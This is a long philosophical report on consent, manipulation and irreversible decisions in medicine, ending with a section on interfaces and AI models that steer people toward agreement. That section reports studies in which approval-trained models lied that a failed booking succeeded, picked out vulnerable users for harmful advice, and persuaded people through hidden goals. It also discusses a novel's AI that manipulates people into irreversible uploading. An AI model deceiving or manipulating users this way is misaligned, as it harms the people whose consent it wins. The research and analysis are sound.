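Control comes in degrees, so perhaps validity does too. Neil Manson has proposed that deception invalidates consent only when it hides a strong dealbreaker, meaning a fact that the person would still have objected to even if she had been rather different. A weak dealbreaker is only just enough to change her decision. A lover's income or taste in music is usually a weak dealbreaker, so lies about such things would usually leave consent valid.

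Bromwich and Millum reply with the example of a woman who won't sleep with married men, but who would not have cared if her life had gone slightly differently. A married man tells her he is single, and she sleeps with him. Telling her the next morning that she might easily not have cared would be no comfort, because she did care when he deceived her. His lie changed her decision, and that was enough for him to control it.

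This seems right about lies, but framing may be different. The married man hid a fact that the woman had made a condition of her consent. The surgical patient who hears both figures, and leans towards surgery because the surgeon dwells on survival, has set no condition that the surgeon broke. If she valued the two options about equally, she has little to complain about. If she had a clear and settled preference against surgery and the surgeon talked her out of it with the word "survive", she has lost much more. Manson's idea of strength is therefore more useful for measuring how much someone has lost through an influence than for deciding which lies are harmless.

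Influence on a patient's decision varies by degree, but the surgeon needs a yes-or-no answer about whether her consent permits the operation. Faden and Beauchamp therefore set a threshold of control beyond which consent is invalid, though they don't say exactly where manipulation crosses it. A surgeon who doubts whether a patient's consent is valid can often strengthen it instead of trying to measure it, by giving her both the survival and mortality rates, asking an anxious relative to leave the room, or asking her again in the morning.

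## Whether irreversible decisions need stronger consent

Asking a patient again in the morning only helps if the surgeon hasn't operated yet. Until then she can withdraw her consent, so any effect the word "survive" had on her judgment has done her very little harm. After the operation she may still find out that the wording swayed her, but it is too late to refuse. It therefore seems natural to hold consent to an irreversible act to a higher standard than consent to something she could stop or undo.

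### Irreversibility and high stakes

An act is irreversible when restoring the earlier situation is impossible, or extremely difficult, within the time that matters. This definition is more useful than the broader one, under which every act is irreversible because nobody can get time back. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) illustrates the broader definition with a couple who go to Greece one July and can never spend that July anywhere else.

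Irreversibility in this sense comes in degrees, and it is different from high stakes. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but calls for no special precautions. Nora's whole retirement depends on her decision about the bond, but if her contract lets her cancel within a year and get her money back, she can undo the decision if she learns about inflation in that time.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Sunstein quotes the economist Anthony Fisher's three conditions for a reversible option to have this extra value: people are uncertain about the costs and benefits, they can expect to learn more with time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. All three conditions often hold for a patient whom a bias may have swayed. She might learn next week, from a leaflet or a second surgeon, that her first impression of the risk was wrong.

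An irreversible act also depends on a single moment of agreement. A patient who takes tablets in effect agrees again every morning, so a framing effect that wears off within a week does limited damage. If a bias leads a patient to agree to have her leg amputated, however, nothing she learns after the operation can undo it. This explains why biases are more dangerous when people can't withdraw their consent, but it doesn't yet show that their consent must meet a higher standard to be valid.

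### Feinberg's sliding standard

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued for such a standard in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that the law may stop people from harming themselves only when they have not truly chosen the harm. He used "voluntary" more broadly than most bioethicists do, so that ignorance and confusion make a choice less voluntary, as does pressure from other people. Hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, so a choice only has to be voluntary enough, and how much is enough depends on what the person might lose.

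If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, it would be kind to warn him, but nobody may stop him by force. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what it is. If he knows and fully understands, the bystander must let him carry on.

Feinberg drew two rules from such cases. A choice must be more voluntary when the harm it risks is more severe or more likely. It must also be more voluntary when the harm is harder to reverse, because anyone who wrongly judges an irrevocable choice to be voluntary can never correct the mistake. Chwang's appeal to high stakes resembles only the first rule.

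The two rules can require different standards. An elderly patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness may lose little by dying soon, so the rule about risk permits a lower standard for this patient than for a depressed young person. But every death is equally final, so the rule about irrevocability sets a minimum for both.

On this view, a bias that only changes how much weight a person gives to a known risk can matter too. Feinberg imagines someone who wants to take heroin and knows it is dangerously addictive, but doesn't fully appreciate the danger. He thinks this choice may not be voluntary enough, and suggests that the person talk to advanced addicts first. If the person then fully appreciates the danger and still wants the drug, he considers the choice voluntary. A patient who can recite a 10% risk of death without taking it seriously might therefore need more help before an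 irreversible operation than before a course of tablets.

Feinberg also thought that if people rarely do something voluntarily, we have reason to suspect that a particular person isn't doing it voluntarily, and so to check more carefully. The lung cancer study gives surgeons a weaker reason for suspicion, since many of the people who chose surgery would have chosen radiation after reading the other figures. That is enough to justify asking each patient again in different words.

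### Whether the standard lets doctors overrule choices they dislike

Medicine also applies a sliding standard to a patient's capacity to decide. An English court held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Under this approach, a patient who wants to stop life-sustaining treatment has to show more capacity than one choosing between two similar antibiotics.

The main worry is that a doctor who dislikes a patient's decision can call it risky, apply a stricter standard and then find that the patient doesn't meet it. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor decided that she lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A therapist then reported that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she had capacity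 after all. The judgment of her capacity seems to have depended partly on her risk of choking.

Feinberg allowed the size of the danger to raise the standard for consent, but not other people's opinion that the goal isn't worth the danger. If a climber is taking a great risk for the view, we may check that she understands the risk, but we may not set a harder test because we care less about views than she does. The distinction is less clear when people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a doctor may see the loss of fertility as a grave harm to a woman who is asking to be sterilized.

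A related objection is that the same patient could be competent to accept an operation but incompetent to refuse it, because refusing is more dangerous. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) replies that a patient is either competent to choose between the options or not, whichever one she picks. If she isn't competent to refuse, her acceptance doesn't count either, and the doctor needs a representative's consent. Choosing between more dangerous options can still require more ability.

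Doctors tend to investigate only the patients who say no. Den Hartogh defends this because examining everybody would be far more intrusive. But it leaves a serious gap for framing effects. A patient who refuses surgery because she heard the mortality figure will probably have to explain herself, while one who accepts because she heard the survival figure may not be checked at all.

den Hartogh also concedes that the sliding standard tends to hide paternalism. He would rather have doctors openly weigh the harm, the patient's own values, her abilities and the wrong of overriding her. This is more candid, but it gives up the principle that nobody may overrule a competent adult for her own good.

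A less drastic option is to keep the standard fixed and demand stronger evidence that the patient meets it. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 works on the subject, of which 22 would raise the standard itself, 12 would raise only the evidence required, and 7 endorsed neither. The two approaches can differ in practice, though some writers doubt it. A patient who clearly reasons well enough for ordinary decisions would meet the fixed standard even if stronger evidence were required, but she might not meet a higher standard.

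Feinberg's own argument about irrevocable harm fits the demand for evidence better. If the problem is that nobody can correct a mistaken judgment about whether a choice was voluntary, the remedy is to judge more carefully. Before an amputation, a surgeon would check more carefully whether a bias had swayed the patient, but would not expect the patient to reason better than other people do.

### Whether later approval shows that consent was valid

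Perhaps a surgeon could instead point to patients who are glad they had the operation. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges with a similar test, which is whether the people nudged would be better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) sets out a version in which people make this judgement afterwards, with all the evidence and free of bias.

What people actually say after an irreversible act is poor evidence, because irreversibility may itself produce approval. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) reports an experiment in which Harvard students on a photography course made two prints that mattered to them and gave one up. Some had a few days in which to swap the prints, while others had to decide for good. Those who could change their minds liked their prints less. Gilbert and Ebert argue that people try to change what they don't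 like and, when they can't, find ways to like it. The students didn't foresee this, and in a further study most people preferred to keep the chance to change their minds.

A photograph matters much less than a leg, and some surgical patients remain bitter for years. But if patients, like people choosing photographs, become more satisfied with a choice when they cannot reverse it, surgeons will hear the most reassuring reports about the decisions that patients had the least chance to correct.

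Regret doesn't prove that consent was invalid either. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, cite a survey in which 77% of people who had had nose-reshaping surgery rated it "worth it", compared with 93% after a tummy tuck. These figures can help future patients decide, but they don't show whose consent was valid. A dissatisfied patient may have knowingly accepted a reasonable risk, and a satisfied one may have agreed because of a misleading sales talk.

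The process that wins a person's consent can also change the values she later uses to judge it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, the government nudges someone who prefers a life without children into adopting a child. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of her later judgment, although it served an end she didn't have when she was nudged.

Asking what a person prefers both before and after the decision doesn't solve the problem. Pettigrew describes a person who values parenthood at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If this person adopts a child, they will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after, but they have exchanged a life they valued at 120 for one they value at 12.

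Pettigrew proposes averaging a person's present and future values. If the present self counts three times as much as the future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. But the same method justifies the nudge in the earlier example, where the person initially values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and wins, as it would whenever the future self has more than a thirtieth of the total weight. Under this method, an influence is justified by its own effect if it makes people love the result enough. The averaged score might help a person decide whether to adopt, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to arrange the change.

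### Choices that change the person who makes them

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it changes what they care about most. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, illustrates this with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire, which you can accept only tonight. A friend who has already accepted says that drinking blood once disgusted him but that he is now very happy, and that you will be too. He may be sincere, but the bite might have given him the desires that now make him happy. Having a child, emigrating and joining the army can be transformative in the same way, and people who give advice after doing these things have already been through a similar change.

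Some surgery may be transformative too. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 55-year-old with tongue cancer. Surgeons rebuilt the patient's mouth with skin and fat from the forearm. The surgeons had explained in detail how the operation would affect eating and speaking, and the patient was satisfied with the explanation. Six months later the patient was depressed and resentful, but didn't dispute having been told what to expect. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon conclude that informed consent is inadequate in such cases, because doctors either provide facts that the patient may be unable to use or can't tell whether they are helping the patient decide well.

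This conclusion seems too pessimistic. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that a new experience often resembles familiar ones closely enough for people to estimate whether they will like it. A medical law researcher writing on a BMJ blog points out that the law accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery, despite their unpredictable effects on people's lives. A patient can adequately understand a decision without knowing how everything will feel, because she can take into account that no description will fully prepare her.

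A patient who can't know what life after an irreversible operation will be like is easier to exploit. A clinic that introduces her only to its happiest former patients gives her an impression of that life that the facts can't provide. The clinic can't justify this by predicting that she will be happy too. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that people making transformative choices might be happy with the result either way. If she would also have been happy without the operation, her later approval is no reason to steer her towards it.

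### Waiting periods for assisted dying

Assisted dying laws generally don't rely on later approval, since the patient will have died, and many make people ask more than once. In Washington State, a terminally ill patient must ask for life-ending drugs twice aloud and once in writing, and two medical professionals must confirm the prognosis and that the request is voluntary. In 2023 the state cut the wait between the spoken requests from 15 days to 7. According to Axios' *New Washington law makes medically assisted death easier to access* (2023), supporters told legislators that some patients were dying or becoming physically unable to ask again before the wait ended.

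Other places have moved in the same direction. The changes below come from *Maine passes amendment to DWD Act* (2025), a summary by the campaign group Death with Dignity; *A choice we should have* (2025), from New Hampshire Public Radio; and *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*, from Victoria's Department of Health.

| Place | Earlier minimum wait | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 20 days | 5 days, from 2023 |
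| Washington | 15 days | 7 days, from 2023 |
| Colorado | 15 days | 7 days, from 2024 |
| Maine | 17 days | Doctors may shorten it, under a 2025 amendment |
| Victoria, Australia | 9 days | 5 days, on the department's list of upcoming changes |

Oregon has kept its 15-day waiting period but exempts patients who are likely to die sooner, as a witness told British MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2025). The MPs examining that bill later rejected amendments that would have doubled its reflection periods. The campaign group My Death, My Decision objected to the amendments in its guide *Assisted dying bill committee* (2025) because too many people would have died while waiting. The bill failed in April 2026, and Mills & Reeve's *Assisted dying Bill returns to Parliament* (2026) reports that another MP introduced a successor that June.

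These reforms responded to the harm caused by delay. None of these accounts measures the benefit of delay, which would require knowing how many people dropped a request during the wait because they had changed their minds.

Death with Dignity reports that 30% of people who obtain the drugs never take them. Some may have changed their minds, while others probably died first or wanted only the reassurance of having the drugs. The irreversible step is taking the drugs, not requesting the prescription. A patient who takes them herself can still withdraw at the last moment, which protects her more than any waiting period can.

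### Sterilisation, regret and delay

American rules on sterilisation grew out of abuse. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that investigations in the 1970s found that the government's Indian Health Service was sterilising Native American women without their knowledge or informed consent. Federal policy now requires women on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to sign a special form at least 30 days before the operation, but privately insured women don't have to wait.

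Regret after sterilisation is a problem, especially among younger women. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization, which followed thousands of women, estimated in 1999 that 20.3% of those sterilised at 30 or younger would express regret within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of those who were older. But regret doesn't show that a bias produced a woman's consent, since she may regret the operation because she has met a new partner or lost a child. A 30-day wait before the operation is unlikely to help her foresee such events ten years ahead.

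The delay also does harm. Many women want the operation straight after giving birth, when they are already in hospital. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* reports that 30% to 50% of them, more than 350,000 patients a year, go home without it. It adds that several studies found the most common reason was a missing or invalid Medicaid form. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients who missed the operation, in which 17% became pregnant again within 27 months.

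The waiting period is only part of the cause. Hospitals also run short of operating rooms, and some patients are too ill for the operation or decide to postpone it. *Association between neighborhood disadvantage and fulfillment of desired postpartum sterilization* reports that the gap between Medicaid and privately insured patients was no longer statistically significant after researchers adjusted for other differences, and suggests that prenatal care partly explains the gap. However, a woman who first sees a doctor late in pregnancy can't sign the consent form in time, so adjusting for prenatal care may remove part of the waiting period's own effect.

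### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose a patient has agreed to an irreversible act. Let *p* be the chance that a bias produced her assent, *q* the chance that waiting reveals it in time, *L* the loss from a mistaken act, and *D* the cost of delay. If the doctor acts at once, the expected loss from a biased decision is *p* × *L*. If the doctor waits, that loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, but the patient bears the cost *D*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when

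*p* × *q* × *L* > *D*.

The following illustration uses invented numbers, with losses on a scale where 100 is the worst mistake.

| Decision | *p* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | *D* | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic surgery, with a week to study both the success and failure rates | 0.2 | 0.25 | 40 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The same surgery, with the same sales talk a week later | 0.2 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.5 | No |
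| Tablets that the patient can stop taking | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Assisted dying, with a 15-day wait | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Assisted dying, with a 5-day wait | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

A week's wait does not benefit the cosmetic patient if she hears nothing new during it. Even an explanation may not raise *q* much, since hardly any of Halpern's seriously ill patients changed their advance directives after learning about the defaults. To make the wait useful, the surgeon should give her something new to think about, such as the other figure or a conversation with someone who regrets the operation.

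The sterilisation rule looks doubtful on similar assumptions. Suppose a bias produced 5% of requests, a month's wait would reveal a tenth of those, and the rule makes one woman in five miss her operation. For every 1,000 women, the wait would then prevent 5 mistaken sterilisations. If 17% of the 200 who missed the operation became pregnant, it would also lead to 34 pregnancies that they had tried to prevent. The wait would be worthwhile only if a mistaken sterilisation were nearly seven times as bad as such a pregnancy. The rule could be justified under different assumptions, particularly where doctors still pressure women to agree.

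The formula counts every agreement produced by a bias as a mistake, but a patient swayed by the word "survive" may have chosen the operation that suits her best. People can also abandon good decisions while they wait, and that loss belongs in *D*. The formula also can't determine whether consent is valid, because a patient can object to a surgeon's manipulation even if waiting would have done more harm than good. The patient usually knows best how much a delay would harm her, so the doctor should at least ask her before imposing one.

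### When waiting or refusing is irreversible

Sunstein says of environmental policy that there may be irreversible losses on every side, and the same is true of medical treatment. A tumour can spread while a patient thinks about surgery, and refusing an operation can be as irreversible as having one. A rule of doing nothing irreversible until the patient's consent is beyond doubt would be cautious, but it could still lead to irreversible harm.

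Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 57-year-old with burns to 65% of the body. The patient agreed to some early procedures, then put off treatment, saying "not ready", and eventually refused even dressing changes. Doctors warned that this would probably be fatal. Psychiatrists never found the patient suicidal, and the patient didn't express a wish to die. Late on, the patient regretted refusing treatment, and then died of infected wounds. Each postponement was reversible when the patient made it, but their combined effect was not.

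If consent to an irreversible decision deserves extra care, so does a refusal like this. That doesn't entitle doctors to treat a competent patient by force, but it gives them reason to ask what "not ready" means, control the pain better, and explain that the alternative to treatment now is death, not later treatment.

When there is real doubt that a patient can decide, treatment may be the most reversible option. John Stuart Mill thought it permissible to seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. Doctors can similarly put a confused patient on a ventilator and switch it off later if she turns out not to want it, but they can't reverse a decision to let her die.

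Sometimes neither option can wait. In another of Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon's cases, a 50-year-old who has cut off a finger with a circular saw can have surgeons either try to reattach it, which would mean months of physiotherapy, or close the wound, which would allow an earlier return to work. The patient "can't be bothered" with the rehabilitation, chooses to have the wound closed, and is content with that three months later. A severed finger doesn't survive for long, so a surgeon who suspects that the patient is giving too much weight to the next few months can't offer a fortnight to reconsider, and any response to the bias has to fit into one conversation.

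## Systems that steer people toward agreement

A surgeon talks to one patient at a time and seldom learns how the patient would have responded to different wording. The operators of a website with a million visitors can find out in a day which wording gets the most people to agree. If they then use that wording, the website is a steering system, meaning an interface, algorithm or AI model whose design or training makes a particular choice by its users more likely. A steering system can exploit biases even if none of its builders has heard of them.

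### Exploiting a bias without meaning to

Software shows different users different versions of a request, counts how many agree to each, and then shows everyone the version that gets the most agreement, whatever people's reasons for agreeing. That version might have a clearer explanation, or it might have a countdown timer or a pre-ticked box.

Suppose 1,000 people use a genetic testing service that asks them to give their DNA data permanently to a research company. However the request is presented, 300 of them would agree and 400 would refuse. The other 300, the middle group, would agree or refuse depending on how it is presented.

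| How the service asks | Agreements | Agreements that depend on the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| With a presentation that wins half of the middle group | 450 | 150 (33%) |
| With a presentation that wins all of the middle group | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| With every presentation, counting only users who always agree | 300 | 0 |

The rise from 450 agreements to 600 comes entirely from the middle group, since no presentation changes anyone else's answer. As the system gets better at winning agreement, each agreement becomes weaker evidence of what the user wants. The company sees only its agreement rate rise from 45% to 60%.

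A single presentation may not persuade everyone in the middle group. If 200 of them respond to reassurance and the other 100 to urgency, the best single presentation gets 500 agreements. The system could win the remaining 100 by learning which users to hurry. It could also try a different presentation on everyone who refuses, which requires no knowledge of the user. Because the gift is permanent, the system needs only one yes and can ask again after each refusal. Someone with a 20% chance of agreeing each time has an 89% chance of agreeing at least once in ten requests.

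Not everyone in the middle group has made a mistake. Some may agree only when the request comes with a clear explanation, and they may be the best-informed users. But a count of agreements doesn't distinguish them from people who panicked at a countdown timer.

### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Most philosophers who write about manipulation think it requires intention. *Online manipulation: Charting the field* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend without realising it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that people can't manipulate each other by accident. If so, and if software has no intentions, software can't manipulate anyone itself and can only make a human manipulator more effective.

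The genetic testing service may not have a human manipulator either. Its designer wanted a good web page and its analyst wanted a higher number. Noggle's 1996 account wouldn't count this as manipulation, because nobody is trying to give the users a faulty belief, desire or emotion. But Kate Manne thinks people can manipulate unwittingly, and Klenk's test of indifference to reasons fits a routine that ignores why people agree. Noggle's later theory might also apply, since its test is whether an influence works by inducing a mistake.

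Selection can produce something that looks like a deliberate trick. Rye came to resemble wheat partly because farmers pulled up the rye plants they could tell apart from wheat, though none of them meant to breed a lookalike. Similarly, a countdown timer that is still on the page after a thousand tests is there because it gets people to agree, even if the designer added it for decoration.

Users can complain that the service would have dropped its wording if it had put people off. A patient whose surgeon quotes survival figures out of habit doesn't have this complaint, because the surgeon would have used the same words either way.

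The company also becomes responsible for what it learns. If it discovers how much its agreements depend on a timer and carries on as before, it is in the same position as Dr Singh, who knew that her patients misunderstood. Kiener's criterion for medical consent, extended to companies, gives a similar result. The company can't justify the timer to a user by saying that more people clicked yes, although it might justify a new explanation by saying that more people could describe what they had agreed to.

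So even if manipulation requires a manipulator, the consent the company obtained may still be invalid. Consent can fail when nobody has done anything wrong, as it did for the patient with undetected Alzheimer's disease. Requiring a manipulator does affect blame, which seems to belong less to the software than to the people who chose what it should count and kept using it.

### Models that learn from approval

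The same thing can happen when developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it to make highly rated replies more likely. Paid raters supply many of the ratings, but a company can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that had already had safety training and rewarded it only for the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. The users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

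In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist, and some approved when it encouraged habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, although nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave the other 98% sensible advice.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. After this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language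 often showed no change.

The researchers also had models write out their reasoning before replying. When the models gave harmful advice, they nearly always justified it by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A system's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether it exploits people, since it can give a well-meaning explanation for a reply that training selected for winning approval.

Results from simulated users don't show how often this happens with real ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a similar kind of selection on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained one model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. On two open models, this raised the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point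 scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of the researchers' attempt to get persuasion, since they hadn't asked for it. When they told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. An operator who rewards persuasion may therefore get false claims that nobody requested and that don't make the system more persuasive.

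### Changed opinions and changed decisions

Those results come from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation. Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Much of this influence may be honest argument, although only 62% of the claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

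Consent is a decision, though, and a change of opinion doesn't always lead to one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came a little closer to measuring decisions by asking 233 people to rate four options before and after talking to an AI agent. Some played a shopper choosing a product such as a fitness tracker. One option suited the shopper best, and the others included a product that probably didn't exist and one with a low price but expensive subscription fees.

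A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden instruction to promote one of the harmful options. It earned 100 points for success and none if the person preferred the best option. A third agent had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second agent and 60% with the third, compared with 28% with the neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62% for the second agent and 36% for the neutral one.) In scenarios about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, the figures were 42% with both the second and third agents and 13% with the neutral agent.

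The list of tactics added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden goal. This suggests that keeping manuals of psychological tricks away from models would do little to prevent manipulation. But the participants were role-playing, and they lost nothing by giving a bad option a high rating.

Newer studies measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models try to get people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and an email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

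The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight ways to get signatures. A mixture of all the tactics, including appeals to emotion and to future regret, raised it by 23.7 points.

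Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already had. A supporter who signs after being encouraged may be doing what she already meant to do, which is much less troubling than a reversal of her settled view. But a developer who tests only a model's effect on opinions could miss its power to get people to act.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. In other experiments, the AI also changed political opinions more than champion debaters did. That advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages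 of human length at human speed, so the advantage seems to depend mostly on how much information the AI can produce.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the closest real counterpart to the DNA example in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Of the people using an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when it tried to persuade people to choose them.

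If the groups were alike, at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book after the sales talk would have chosen an unsponsored one after a neutral description. That share is slightly higher than in the DNA example, where half of the agreements depend on the presentation. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's sales talk worked even though those books were on average no better than the others.

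The readers didn't seem to mind much. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept their book rather than take a dollar, with no significant difference between groups. In the groups that had heard a sales talk, about 5 percentage points fewer kept their book after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. Perhaps most people had found a book they liked. They may also have cared too little to change their minds, as with Chile's cookie screens.

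In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both beliefs and behaviour in nine studies at Google DeepMind. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a risky investment fund, and in one condition it was also told to use manipulative tactics. Other participants read one-sided cards.

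Talking to the model made people more likely to stake their bonus on an investment than reading the cards did, but it had no significant effect on what they did about health supplements. In the political conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions were about equally effective, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to measure a model's influence.

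People in these experiments gave away only pennies, signatures and a choice of book, which is far less serious than consenting to an amputation. Researchers could hardly test much more ethically. High stakes might make people more careful, or more frightened and eager for guidance. The experiments do show that a short conversation can change what people agree to, often without their noticing.

### An AI that needs people to say yes

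The novel *Friendship Is Optimal*, published online in 2012 under the name Iceman, depicts an extreme case of this. An AI called CelestAI runs a virtual world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its goal is to satisfy people's values there, and it wants everyone to upload their minds. It is not allowed to upload anyone without their consent, and uploading can't be undone.

CelestAI may tell employees of the company that made it only things it believes. It still gets nearly everybody to agree to upload. It chooses which facts to mention and when, tells each person the story most likely to move them, and arranges their circumstances. As more people upload, fewer are left to keep ordinary life going, so staying behind becomes less attractive. CelestAI denies that this is coercion, arguing that people's own choices bring them closer to uploading.

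Mandava and Millum would call much of this circumstantial manipulation, which on their view is wrong but leaves consent valid as long as people have a reasonable alternative. Staying seems a less reasonable alternative with each neighbour who uploads. Dougherty's principle covers penalties that someone attaches to refusing, and living in a society that CelestAI has deliberately emptied could be such a penalty. The early volunteers' consent is harder to judge. They had ordinary lives to return to and heard nothing false, but CelestAI could predict which true sentence would get them to agree.

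The requirement of consent also protects people less than its designers presumably hoped. It rules out force, but it gives CelestAI a reason to produce consent by every other means. It protects people only to the extent that it defines what doesn't count as consent.

Readers of the novel argued on a forum about whether anyone could write such a definition. They were discussing Lars, an uploaded character who lives for simple pleasures, and whether a well-meaning AI should try to change what he wants. One reader proposed that the AI may tell Lars facts he doesn't know, point out conflicts between his preferences, and offer him new moral arguments, but may not hum a tune that overwrites a preference by exploiting a flaw in his brain. The reader argued that Lars would still be recognisably himself after an argument, but not after the tune, and admitted that this boundary was moral rather than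 natural.

Another reader replied that a sufficiently clever AI wouldn't need the tune. Nobody's preferences are perfectly consistent, and the AI could use the inconsistencies to lead Lars almost anywhere by small steps, each of them a fair argument or a true fact. If we ban "hacking" a mind without defining it exactly, the AI will either get stuck or reach the same outcome by a permitted route. This reader saw no reason to prefer one route to the other if the outcome is the same.

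The last step is mistaken, at least for consent, because people can object to how a decision came about even if they like the result. But the point about small steps is a strong objection to any list of permitted moves.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that promotes a favoured product by choosing which questions to ask, without ever praising the product. If the favoured laptop has an excellent battery, the assistant asks about battery life and not about weight. The customer answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows from the answers, even though the customer cares more about weight. In a test with simulated customers, a mild commercial instruction did not change the outcome, but an explicit instruction to steer customers through its questions did.

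The assistant's way of choosing questions in that conversation is objectionable, even though no single question is. This suggests that asking whether a system chose its steps for the outcome they lead to is a better rule than a list of permitted moves. Testers could give the same assistant a different product to favour and see whether its questions change. If they do, the assistant is choosing questions to suit the seller. This test wouldn't define which kinds of influence are permitted, but it would catch many cases that checking each sentence would miss.

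### What current rules forbid

Several laws restrict manipulative design. The main ones in the European Union are the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. California's privacy law covers "dark patterns", which are interface designs that trick or push users into choices. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish rules for their own AI models. Anthropic's are in a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which this report describes in its December 2025 version.

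| Rule | What it forbids | Does it require intention? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where significant harm results or is likely | No, the effect can be enough |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their free and informed decisions, through the design of an interface | No |
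| California privacy law | Treating agreement won through a dark pattern as consent to the use of personal data | No |
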